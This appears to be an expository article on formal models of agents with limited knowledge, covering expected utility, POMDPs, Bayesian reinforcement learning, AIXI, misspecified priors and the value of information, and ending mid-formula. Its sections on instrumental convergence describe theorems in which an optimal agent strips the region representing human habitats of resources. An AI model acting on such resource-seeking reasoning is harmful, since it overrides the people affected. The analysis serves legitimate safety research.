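# Agents with limited knowledge: information and sensors as resources in formal models of AI decision-making

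## The all-knowing agent and what it assumes

An agent model is a mathematical description of something that chooses actions to bring about outcomes it values. Economists use such models to describe how people choose, philosophers to work out how people ought to choose, and AI safety researchers to predict what very capable machines would do. Some of the best-known predictions assume an omniscient agent, an idealised one that knows the state of its world, the effects of its actions and every logical consequence of what it knows. Real agents know far less. They learn about their surroundings through sensors, such as cameras, instruments or database queries, which usually take energy, time or money to use. For these agents, information is a resource in the same sense as fuel or land, because it lets them do things they otherwise could not.

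### States, actions and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. In the standard vocabulary, the *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, though here all that matters is whether it rains. The walker has two *actions*, taking the umbrella and leaving it. Each action leads to an outcome in each state, and *utility* is a number representing how much the walker values that outcome.

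| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The *expected utility* of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, while leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. So an agent that maximises expected utility takes the umbrella, and would leave it only if the chance of rain fell below one half.

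When the walker does not know the weather, the best choice can depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order. Suppose the walker assigns 8 to being dry and free, 4 to being dry but encumbered and 2 to being wet. The order is the same as before, but leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4.4, against 4 for taking it, so leaving it becomes the better choice. A walker who knew the weather would need only the order of the outcomes to decide, and would take the umbrella in rain and leave it in dry weather under both sets of numbers.

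A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history of observations, where an observation is a signal whose probability depends on the state. One policy for a walker who looks at the sky first is to take the umbrella if the clouds are dark and leave it otherwise. A walker who cannot look has only two simple policies, always taking the umbrella or always leaving it. A fixed list of actions over many steps is also a policy, but it ignores all observations.

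### Three things an agent can know

The walker may not know the weather, whether the umbrella will hold up in the wind, or the answer to a sum that nobody has yet worked out. These are different kinds of knowledge, and a modeller can give the walker any of them without the others.

An agent's sensors supply its knowledge of the current state. In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Russell and Norvig (2010) call an environment fully observable if the agent's sensors give it access to the complete state at each point in time. A robot vacuum cleaner that detects dirt only in the square beneath it cannot tell whether the next square is clean, so its environment is partially observable.

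Knowing the laws means knowing what actions do. Russell and Norvig call an environment "known" if the agent knows the outcome of every action, or the probabilities of the outcomes where chance plays a part. They stress that this is separate from seeing the state. A solitaire player knows all the rules but cannot see the face-down cards. Someone starting a new video game may see everything on the screen and not know what the buttons do.

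Russell and Norvig observe that an agent that knows its environment completely in advance need not perceive or learn. They also call such an agent fragile and give the example of the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance of its nest. If someone takes the ball away on the journey, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Its evolved behaviour relies on the assumption that it still has the ball, and fails when that assumption is wrong. An agent can safely do without sensors only if its map, meaning its stored information about the world, is complete and correct.

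A chess player who sees the whole board and knows every rule can still lose. The position and the rules determine which moves are good, but the player has not worked out what follows from them. Philosophers call an agent logically omniscient if it knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* traces this idea to the usual formal treatment of knowledge, in which an agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every possible world the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. If B follows from A, then B is true in every world where A is true. An agent that knows A therefore counts as knowing B, however long the proof, and as knowing every theorem of logic. Jaakko Hintikka, whose *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) set out an early logic of this kind, pointed out that people do not fit it, because someone may know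 one thing and fail to see that it entails another, particularly when the statements are complicated.

### A universe with nothing hidden

Omniscient agents became important for AI safety because of an argument about resources. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that capable AI systems with almost any goal would have reason to preserve themselves and to amass resources such as matter and computing power. Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. A convergent instrumental goal is one that most agents would pursue because it is useful for most final goals. Frank Tipler objected that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone, and Mark Waser objected that cooperation and trade are convergent goals too.

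In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) built a mathematical model to test these claims. Soares was then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with risks from advanced AI. MIRI announced the work in November 2015 in *New paper*, which presents the model as a way to make Omohundro's and Bostrom's verbal arguments more precise.

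The model's universe has a finite number of regions, each of which is in some state at each time step. The agent chooses one action for each region, and a deterministic transition function gives the region's next state based on its current state and the action. The agent also has a pool of resources. At each step it divides them among the regions, and any it doesn't allocate stay in the pool. The actions available in a region depend on the resources allocated there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Regions influence each other only through this pool. Resources include technology as well as energy and matter. For example, the model can represent space travel by making some regions unreachable until the agent has acquired and spent the right items.

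The agent's utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states. Only the final states count, and the agent decides when to halt, so delay does not lower its utility. A *strategy* is a complete sequence of actions together with the allocation of resources at each step, and it is feasible if the agent has the resources for each action when it takes that action. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define the agent as carrying out whichever feasible strategy has the highest utility. The philosopher Thorstad (2024) calls this construction the Regional Allocation Model in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

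### What the theorems establish

The theorems concern regions to which the agent is *indifferent*, meaning that all states of the region have the same utility for it. The agent acts in such a region only for the sake of resources it can use elsewhere. A *cheap lunch* is a series of actions in one region in which every step returns at least the resources the agent put in, and at least one step yields new ones. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the idea with solar panels, which take energy to make and later return that energy. But their formal definition requires every step to return what it used, so solar panels qualify only if one time step is long enough to include both making them and recovering the energy.

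Theorem 1 concerns an agent that is indifferent to a region and has an optimal strategy that produces no resources there. If the region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the strategy leaves idle, then there is also an optimal strategy that produces resources in the region. The proof replaces the agent's actions in that region with the cheap lunch and keeps its actions everywhere else. The agent's resource pool is never smaller than before at any step, so those other actions remain possible and the other regions end up exactly as they would have. Because the agent does not care how the region with the lunch ends up, total utility is unchanged and the new strategy is also optimal. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so where one exists the result holds whatever the agent values in other regions. The theorem does not show that the agent will take the lunch, because leaving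 it is also optimal.

Theorem 2 gives a condition under which every optimal strategy includes at least one resource-producing action in the region. Let *u* be the highest utility the agent can get outside the region without resources from inside it. The condition is that a cheap lunch in the region supplies the resources for some strategy elsewhere that is worth more than *u*. An agent that produces no resources in the region can get at most *u* from the rest of the universe, while an agent that takes the cheap lunch gets more, and the region itself contributes the same utility either way.

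In Theorem 3, the agent may care about the region to some degree. Δ is the gap in utility between the region's best and worst states. If a strategy using the region's resources is worth more than *u* + Δ, the conclusion of Theorem 2 still holds. In the worst case considered in the proof, taking the resources leaves the region in its worst state and the agent loses Δ, but it gains more than that elsewhere. For example, suppose the agent can reach a utility of 10 without the region's resources and 14 with them. If the region's states differ in utility by at most 3, the agent will take resources there. If they differ by 5, the theorem doesn't guarantee either outcome.

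Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a partial confirmation of Omohundro's thesis and acknowledge that the mathematics is not difficult. The confirmation is only partial because the theorems guarantee one resource-producing action in the region, which is much less than taking all its resources. Thorstad objects that the model yields a claim about trade-offs between values, a familiar subject to which talk of instrumental convergence adds little. That description fits Theorem 3, in which the agent sacrifices something it values for something it values more. It fits Theorem 2 less well, because there the agent gives up nothing it cares about.

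### The Bit Universe

A small example in the same paper, the Bit Universe, goes further than the theorems. Each region has *m* places, each holding a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. At each step the agent may burn one bit per region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields one unit of energy. It may also use one unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. The agent's utility is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

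In an example with two regions of three places each, region *g* holds 0, 0, 0 and has weight 1, while region *h* holds 1, 0, 1 and has weight *w*. The agent begins with no energy. If *w* is zero, the agent burns all three bits in *h* and uses the energy to turn the three 0s in *g* into 1s, for a utility of 3. If it left *h* alone, it could only burn one bit of *g* to flip another, for a utility of 1. Burning all of *h* is still best for any *w* below one half, so a little concern for *h* changes nothing. When *w* is between one half and 1, the agent burns the 0 in *h*, keeps the two 1s, and ends with a utility of 2 + 2*w*. It stops burning bits in *h* only when *w* is above 1, and even then it interferes by burning a bit of *g* to turn the 0 in *h* into a 1.

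The general result for an indifferent agent is that, if the agent values the other regions and they contain at least *m* 0s in total, every optimal strategy burns all the bits of *h* or all but one. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove this by contradiction, showing that the agent could improve on any supposedly optimal strategy that leaves two bits of *h* unburned. If a 0 remains outside *h*, the agent could raise its utility by burning one of the two bits and using the energy to change that 0 to a 1. If no 0 remains outside *h*, the agent must have burned a bit there, because turning *m* 0s into 1s takes *m* units of energy and *h* supplied at most *m* − 2 (assuming the agent began with no stored energy). The agent could then have raised its utility by burning one of the spare bits in *h* instead of the outside bit, and using the other to make sure that the outside bit ended as a 1.

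When the agent does value *h*, at most one 0 remains there. The agent turns the bits into 1s or burns them, depending on the weights and on what else there is to burn. Region *h* is meant to represent where humans live. They have their own preferences about it, and an agent that pushes the region to an extreme is unlikely to satisfy them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares answer Tipler in the same way. The asteroid belt holds more energy than the Earth, but this does not protect the Earth, because an agent can use both. The Earth would be safe only if stripping the biosphere took more resources than it yielded. They think this is implausible, since each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight per day and the biomass on an average square metre holds about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy. Waser's point about trade holds only while trade brings in more than taking by force. This reasoning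 is sound within the model. But in the Bit Universe, the agent knows exactly what a bit will yield before burning it, and knows which bits elsewhere are worth flipping. An agent that could not read the bits might spend its energy turning 1s into 0s.

### Where the omniscience comes from

Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge in their section "Bounding the Agent" that assuming a system can maximise expected utility amounts to assuming it is "more or less omniscient". Practical algorithms must rely on heuristics and approximations, so the model may have little bearing on which strategies a particular bounded agent will find, and it cannot show when such an agent would start to seize resources. They still predict that if an ideal maximiser would find a way to strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful approximate maximiser would very likely do so too, provided it could figure out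 how. They also expect that a model of bounded agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power and information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

The caveat misplaces the assumption of omniscience, because maximising expected utility does not require an agent to know the state of the world. The walker with the umbrella does it by assigning probabilities to the weather. Russell and Norvig make the same distinction with a man who crosses an empty street in Paris and is killed by a cargo door that fell from an airliner at 33,000 feet. His decision to cross was rational, because rationality in their account means maximising expected performance. Maximising actual performance, which they call perfection, would require knowing the future. Even so, a rational agent looks both ways before it steps into a busy road, because looking improves its prospects.

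Maximisation does demand a great deal of reasoning. An agent that always picks the best of all feasible strategies must know the consequences of every one of them, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares are right that no practical system can do this in a realistic environment. But that knowledge is logical. Their model also assumes knowledge of the state and the laws, because it leaves out probabilities and observations. The universe starts in one definite state and every action has one definite result, so the agent has no need to calculate expected utility. It settles on a complete list of actions at the start and has no reason to revise it, because nothing that happens later can surprise it. The utilities reflect the same assumption, since only the order of the final outcomes matters, as with the walker who knows the weather. Any rescaling of total utility that preserved this order would leave every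 choice unchanged.

Later theorems relax some of this. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that most of the theorems build on the work of Alexander Turner and colleagues, with Benson-Tilsen and Soares the exception. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a model in which actions may have random effects but the agent always sees the current state. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, criticises the earlier theorems, including those about regions, for making substantial assumptions about the agent's situation, and instead uses decision trees that contain chance events. The agent cannot foresee how a chance event will turn out, but it knows the whole tree, including every probability, and which branch it has reached, so it is uncertain only about the future.

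A reader of *Walkthrough of ‘Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals’*, a blog post explaining the paper, objected to calling the instrumental convergence thesis "proven". The commenter wrote that a toy model cannot prove the thesis, and that it remains to be found out how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter nevertheless expected instrumental convergence to appear across a wide class of toy models. The agent's knowledge is an obvious thing to vary, since every real agent lacks some. An omniscient agent has no use for a sensor and would spend no energy on one, so a model with limited knowledge could test whether an agent that must acquire knowledge of its environment behaves differently.

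## How a model represents what an agent does not know

A robot moving through a large office building may not know where it is, because it sometimes stays put or overshoots when it tries to move to the next junction, and its sensors sometimes report a corridor as a corner. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses this robot to introduce the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its world. Operations researchers had developed the model earlier, and the paper connects their work to planning in AI.

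### The parts of the model

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate POMDPs with the tiger problem. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open a door or listen for the tiger first. Listening carries a small penalty, and the agent sometimes hears the tiger behind the wrong door. A POMDP describes this problem in six parts.

| Part | Meaning | In the tiger problem |
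|---|---|---|
| States | the ways the world might be, which the agent cannot see directly | tiger on the left; tiger on the right |
| Actions | what the agent can do | open left; open right; listen |
| Transition probabilities, *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) | the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* | listening leaves the tiger where it is; opening a door starts a new round with the tiger behind a random door |
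| Rewards, *R*(*s*, *a*) | the expected immediate payoff of action *a* in state *s* | +10 for the right door; −100 for the tiger; −1 for listening |
| Observations | the signals the agent can receive | tiger heard on the left; tiger heard on the right |
| Observation probabilities, *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) | the chance of signal *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′* | after listening, the correct side with probability 0.85; after opening a door, either side with probability 0.5 |

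The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward. If the problem has no fixed end, modellers usually discount later rewards so the total stays finite. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. The ordinary Markov decision process that Turner and colleagues used for their theorems about power has only the first four parts.

The observation probabilities describe the agent's sensor. A perfect sensor would give a different signal in each state. At the other extreme, the sound the agent hears after opening a door is equally likely in both states, so the agent learns nothing from it about where the tiger is now.

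### Keeping track of a hidden state

If the robot responded only to its latest observation, it would do the same thing in all corridors that looked alike. It can do better by remembering what it has done and seen, but a complete record grows with every step. The belief state replaces this record with one probability for each possible state.

The agent updates its belief in two stages. It first works out how likely its action was to lead to each state *s′*, adding up the ways of getting there from every state it might have been in. It then multiplies the result by the probability of its observation in *s′*, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1:

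*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) × Σₛ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

Here *b* is the old belief, *b′* is the new one, and Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) is the overall probability of receiving that observation.

In the tiger problem, the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each side. Listening does not move the tiger, so only the second stage matters. Suppose the agent hears the tiger on the left. The probability that the tiger is on the left and the agent hears it there is 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425, and the probability that it is on the right but the agent hears it on the left is 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. These sum to 0.5, so the new probability of "left" is 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85. If the agent listens again and hears the tiger on the left, the probability rises to 0.7225 / 0.745, or about 0.97. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, the probability falls back to 0.5.

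An agent can also learn from failing to observe something. In another example from the same paper, a robot is in a corridor of four squares, with its goal in the third. The other three squares look identical, and the robot initially assigns a probability of one third to being in each. Its moves succeed 90% of the time and otherwise take it the opposite way. If it moves east and does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After another move east without seeing the goal, the probability for the fourth square rises to 0.74.

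The belief state is all the agent needs to remember, because the future depends on the past only through the present state, and the belief contains everything the past reveals about that state. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. An agent that has heard left, right and left has the same belief as one that has heard left once, so both should take the same action next.

In the tiger problem, the agent's memory can be even simpler. Kaelbling and colleagues find that the best long-run policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, so the agent only has to track that difference. With a sensor that is right 65% of the time, the required difference rises to five. Remembering only the most likely state would not be enough, because an agent that gives "left" a probability of 0.51 has the same best guess as one that gives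 it 0.97, but only the second should risk opening the right-hand door.

These results show that an agent can act optimally by tracking a belief state, but Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that they do not show the agent must track one.

### The belief as a state

The agent knows what it believes about the tiger's location, even though it does not know the location itself. Kaelbling and colleagues use this fact to rewrite any POMDP as a fully observed problem whose states are the agent's possible beliefs. The actions stay the same. The reward for an action is its average reward over the world's states, weighted by the belief. The probability of moving from one belief to another is the probability of receiving an observation that produces that change.

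In the tiger problem, an agent whose belief starts at 0.5 moves to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability after listening once. If it is at 0.85 and listens again, it moves to about 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. The weighted average of these two outcomes is 0.85, the same as its belief before the second listen. The agent can expect listening to make it better informed without expecting its belief to rise or fall on average.

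The agent's reward is calculated from its beliefs about which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that if the agent's model is correct, its beliefs match the true probabilities, so the calculated reward is the reward it should expect. The agent cannot increase this reward by choosing to believe that it is in a good state, because its beliefs change only according to the update rule.

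In this construction, the agent's map is part of the state, and the agent can choose actions to improve it. The model needs no separate category for gathering information, since most actions affect both the world and what the agent knows. The best policy accounts for both effects. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions gains information but arrives later, and one that crashes at a dead end learns that the road ends there.

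*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an online essay, models the agent's memory as a set of internal states, separate from the states of the environment. In this model, a POMDP agent's internal states are probability distributions, which it updates by Bayes' rule. There are infinitely many such distributions, so an agent with finite memory cannot store every possible belief exactly.

An ignorant agent is therefore formally a fully informed agent in a larger problem. A theorem about fully informed agents also applies to ignorant ones if its assumptions hold in the larger problem, which needs checking in each case. Even the two states of the tiger problem become a continuous range of beliefs, and the reward at each belief depends on the rewards in the two original states. A theorem that requires each state's reward to be independent of the others would not apply.

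The agent in this model still knows a great deal, which is easy to overlook. Kaelbling and colleagues assume "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", which includes the accuracy of the sensor. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem believes that its hearing is 85% accurate when the true figure is 65%. It will still open a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. It will be about 97% confident but choose correctly only about 78% of the time. The agent would not detect the mistake through its belief update, which takes the 85% figure as given.

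### Learning the laws

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities can treat them as another hidden part of the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2016) describes one version of this, the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent sees the physical state and, for each state and action, counts how often each next state has followed. It starts with invented counts that represent its prior, the probabilities it assigns before it has any evidence. The physical state and the counts together form a *hyper-state*.

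Suppose a robot's counts for a button are three openings of a door and one failure, so it estimates a 3/4 chance that the next press will open the door. If the door opens, the counts become four and one and the estimate rises to 4/5. If it stays shut, they become three and two and the estimate falls to 3/5. Before pressing the button, the robot can calculate both updates, work out how each would change its later choices, and include the benefit of learning in the expected reward of the press.

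The best policy in this larger problem is called *Bayes-optimal*. It balances an action's immediate reward against the usefulness of what the agent could learn from it. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) notes that a Bayes-optimal agent tends to earn less reward than one that already knows the laws, because it must use some of its actions to learn them.

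The number of hyper-states grows quickly. If every state can follow every other, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues calculate that |*S*|ᵗ hyper-states are reachable after *t* steps, where |*S*| is the number of physical states. With five physical states, nearly ten million are reachable after ten steps. Practical methods therefore approximate the Bayes-optimal policy. In Thompson sampling, for example, the agent draws one possible set of laws at random according to its current beliefs, does what would be best under those laws, and uses the result to update its beliefs. It tries unfamiliar actions because it sometimes draws a set of laws under which they are best.

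An agent may be unable to see the state and also not know the laws. It then can't be sure of its counts, because it doesn't know which states it has passed through. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) describes the solution, which is to include the counts in the hidden state. This produces a larger POMDP, in which the agent can use the same belief update as before.

### An agent that considers every computable world

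Even a Bayes-adaptive agent begins with a list of the possible physical states. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, needs no such list. At each step it chooses an action and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. An environment is any rule that gives the probability of each percept after each history of actions and percepts. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and combines their predictions in a weighted average. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the formula:

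ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ_ν *w*(ν) × ν(percepts | actions)

Here ν is an environment and *w*(ν) is the weight the prior gives it. AIXI is the policy with the highest expected reward in the combined environment ξ. The usual weight is 2 to the power −*K*, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program for the environment. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight. As percepts arrive, the weight shifts towards the environments that gave them the highest probability.

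*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can earn a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular one. AIXI cannot be built, because no program can compute its choices. Of the three kinds of knowledge an agent can have, AIXI starts without knowledge of the state or the laws, but it can reason without limit.

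### A prior that stops exploration

The length of a program depends on the programming language. For pure prediction this hardly matters, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that a badly chosen language can give AIXI a prior that keeps it from ever exploring, even though that prior still assigns some weight to every computable environment.

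Leike and Hutter call their main example the dogmatic prior. It can be built for any policy that a computer could follow, such as always pressing the same button. They start with an ordinary mixture of environments and add one more, which behaves exactly like the mixture as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent ever departs from the policy, the added environment gives zero reward forever, which they call "hell". The weights of the added environment and the ordinary mixture are in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number.

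While AIXI keeps to the policy, the two predict the same percepts, so nothing it observes can change their relative weights. Suppose ε is 0.01 and values run from 0 to 1. AIXI then gives the added environment a probability of about 99% for as long as it follows the policy. If it departed from the policy, it could expect a value of at most 0.0099, the 0.99% chance that hell does not exist multiplied by the highest possible value. As long as it expects more than 0.01 from keeping to the policy, it will not try anything else, so it never discovers that hell does not exist.

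Leike and Hutter consider a task in which the agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half right. In a bandit problem, where the agent repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown rewards, AIXI can stay forever on any arm that gives some reward. It still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it generally does not learn what other actions would have led to.

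This prior is contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that the programming languages behind their examples should count as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural programming language. One proposal is to call a language natural if it can run programs from an ordinary reference language with only a short translator. The dogmatic language passes this test, since the translator is only 7 bits long when ε is 0.01. A translator in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple. Any such test also depends on the choice of reference language.

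The problem affects Bayesian agents in general. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start earning them early, when it still relies heavily on its prior. If it explores too little, it never corrects the prior's mistakes. Leike and Hutter mention an exception. In a class of fully observed worlds where the agent can always recover from a mistake, a Bayes-optimal policy eventually becomes as good as the best policy if the agent looks further and further ahead.

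Adding exploration helps in other worlds too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, and Leike and Hutter discuss an agent called BayesExp, which explores enough to approach the best possible performance on average over time in every computable environment. But BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. This standard of performance compares it only with the best that an agent could do from its current position, so BayesExp can also meet the standard by entering a trap where every action is equally bad.

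A Bayesian agent explores when its prior makes the likely benefit of learning greater than the expected loss from exploring, so ignorance alone is not enough to make it explore. Two agents with the same goal and sensors but different priors can therefore behave differently, with one exploring and the other not.

### When the true world is missing from the prior

The dogmatic prior gives the true environment some weight, but too little. Bayesian learning is less reliable when the prior gives it none. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses the term *realizability* for the assumption that the prior includes the true environment. This assumption is hard for a real agent to satisfy, because the agent is smaller than the world it belongs to and cannot hold a complete description of it.

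Some guarantees hold even if the prior does not contain the true environment. Demski and Garrabrant compare the environments in a prior to experts whom the agent trusts to different degrees. If an expert starts with a weight of 1/1024, the agent's total prediction error can never exceed that expert's by more than 10 bits, whatever the world is like. Error here is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability assigned to what actually happened. AIXI's predictions are therefore nearly as good in the long run as those of any computable predictor, even if the world is not computable.

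But the guarantee covers only predictions. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume realizability. Without it, an agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of hidden quantities may be wrong, and its beliefs may never settle. This last failure can happen in a variant of the tiger problem where the sensor is broken and reports left or right at random, but the agent's prior allows only for a sensor that is 85% accurate. If the agent just keeps listening, its belief depends on how many more times it has heard left than right. Over time, that difference reaches arbitrarily large positive and negative values, so the agent alternates forever between being almost certain that the tiger is on the left and almost certain that it is on the right.

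Economists call a prior *misspecified* if it rules out the truth, and they have studied what happens when an agent with such a prior also chooses its own evidence. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) describes a loop in which the agent's actions affect what it observes, it interprets the observations through a faulty model, and its new beliefs change its next actions. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, note that an agent can always expect its own beliefs to converge, but this expectation relies on its prior, and the beliefs need not converge if the prior rules out the truth. They may also stay wrong even if the agent keeps experimenting, although exploration can fully correct a bad prior that includes the truth.

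Patience can make learning worse when an agent's prior is misspecified. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, give an example with three actions in which an agent's beliefs converge if it cares only about its immediate payoff, but not if it is sufficiently patient. With a correct prior, one would expect the patient agent to learn more, because it has more reason to gather information.

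### Sets of probabilities

An agent that cannot list all the possibilities might do better to use a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions it regards as admissible, than to assign a single probability to each possibility. For example, it might hold only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. Economists call uncertainty without definite probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is natural to read AIXI's beliefs as a set of probability distributions. Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing predictions after a while, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept may sum to less than 1. Suppose there are two possible percepts, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. Some researchers have interpreted the missing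 0.2 as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this, and suggest treating the 0.2 as total ignorance instead. The probability of the first percept could then be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. One action may look better than another under some of these distributions and worse under others, so the agent also needs a rule for choosing between them.

One such rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. It is part of infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020 as a theory for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built the first working agent of this type. In one test it chose repeatedly between two arms. The first gave a reward with a probability between 0.3 and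 0.7 and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown and possibly hostile process could change both probabilities at every step. The worst cases are 0.3 and 0.4, so the agent always chose the second arm, and would do so however often the first had given a reward. Aryal and colleagues defend this as correct in a world where good results might be bait, and acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the two ranges would also choose the second arm.

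In a second test, the agent could learn. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent did not know which was which. In "risky" worlds, the 70% arm could also produce a catastrophic reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was the 70% arm, but none to whether the world was risky. The table compares it with a Bayesian agent that always chose the action with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for an agent that knows the true world.

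| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | infra-Bayesian | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | infra-Bayesian | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, and no better than one with an accurate prior. Its caution led to high regret when most worlds were safe. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so with a median regret of 39.6 it typically chose the worse arm 99 times. Like AIXI with a dogmatic prior, it avoided the better option to guard against a very unlikely disaster. The experiment also doesn't test everything the theory is meant to handle, because both agents' hypotheses included the true world. Even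 the Bayesian with the badly wrong prior gave the risky world a probability of 1%.

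## What an observation is worth, and when it is worth less than nothing

An agent that keeps a belief state can calculate the value of an observation before making it. For each signal it might receive, the agent works out how its beliefs would change, which action it would then choose, and the expected utility of that action. It averages these utilities, weighted by the probability of each signal, and subtracts the expected utility of choosing without the observation. The difference is the value of information.

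### Perfect and imperfect information

The walker from the umbrella example, knowing only that the probability of rain is 0.6, takes the umbrella and gets 5. A walker who could first find out the weather for certain would take the umbrella only if it was going to rain, for an expected utility of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. The difference, 2, is the *value of perfect information*. No observation of the weather can be worth more than this to the walker.

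Most sensors are imperfect. Suppose the walker can read a forecast that is right 90% of the time, whatever the weather. Each entry below is the probability of a forecast multiplied by the expected utility of an action after that forecast.

| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2.9 | 2.1 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0.4 | 3.6 | 4 |

A walker who ignores the forecast has to pick one row, and the better row gives 5. Reading the forecast lets the walker pick the better entry in each column, which gives 2.9 + 3.6 = 6.5, so the forecast is worth 1.5.

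An observation has value only if it could change what the agent does. For a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, a forecast that is right 80% of the time is worth 1, and one that is right 60% of the time is worth nothing. A forecast that is right 55% of the time still carries some information about the weather, but the walker's best choice is to take the umbrella even after a dry forecast.

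### Good's theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each follows correctly from its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving that, if an observation is free, the expected utility of observing and then choosing is at least as high as that of choosing straight away. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof, which generalises the table above.

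For each action *a* and observation *o*, let

*f*(*a*, *o*) = Σₛ P(*s*) × P(*o* | *s*) × U(*a*, *s*)

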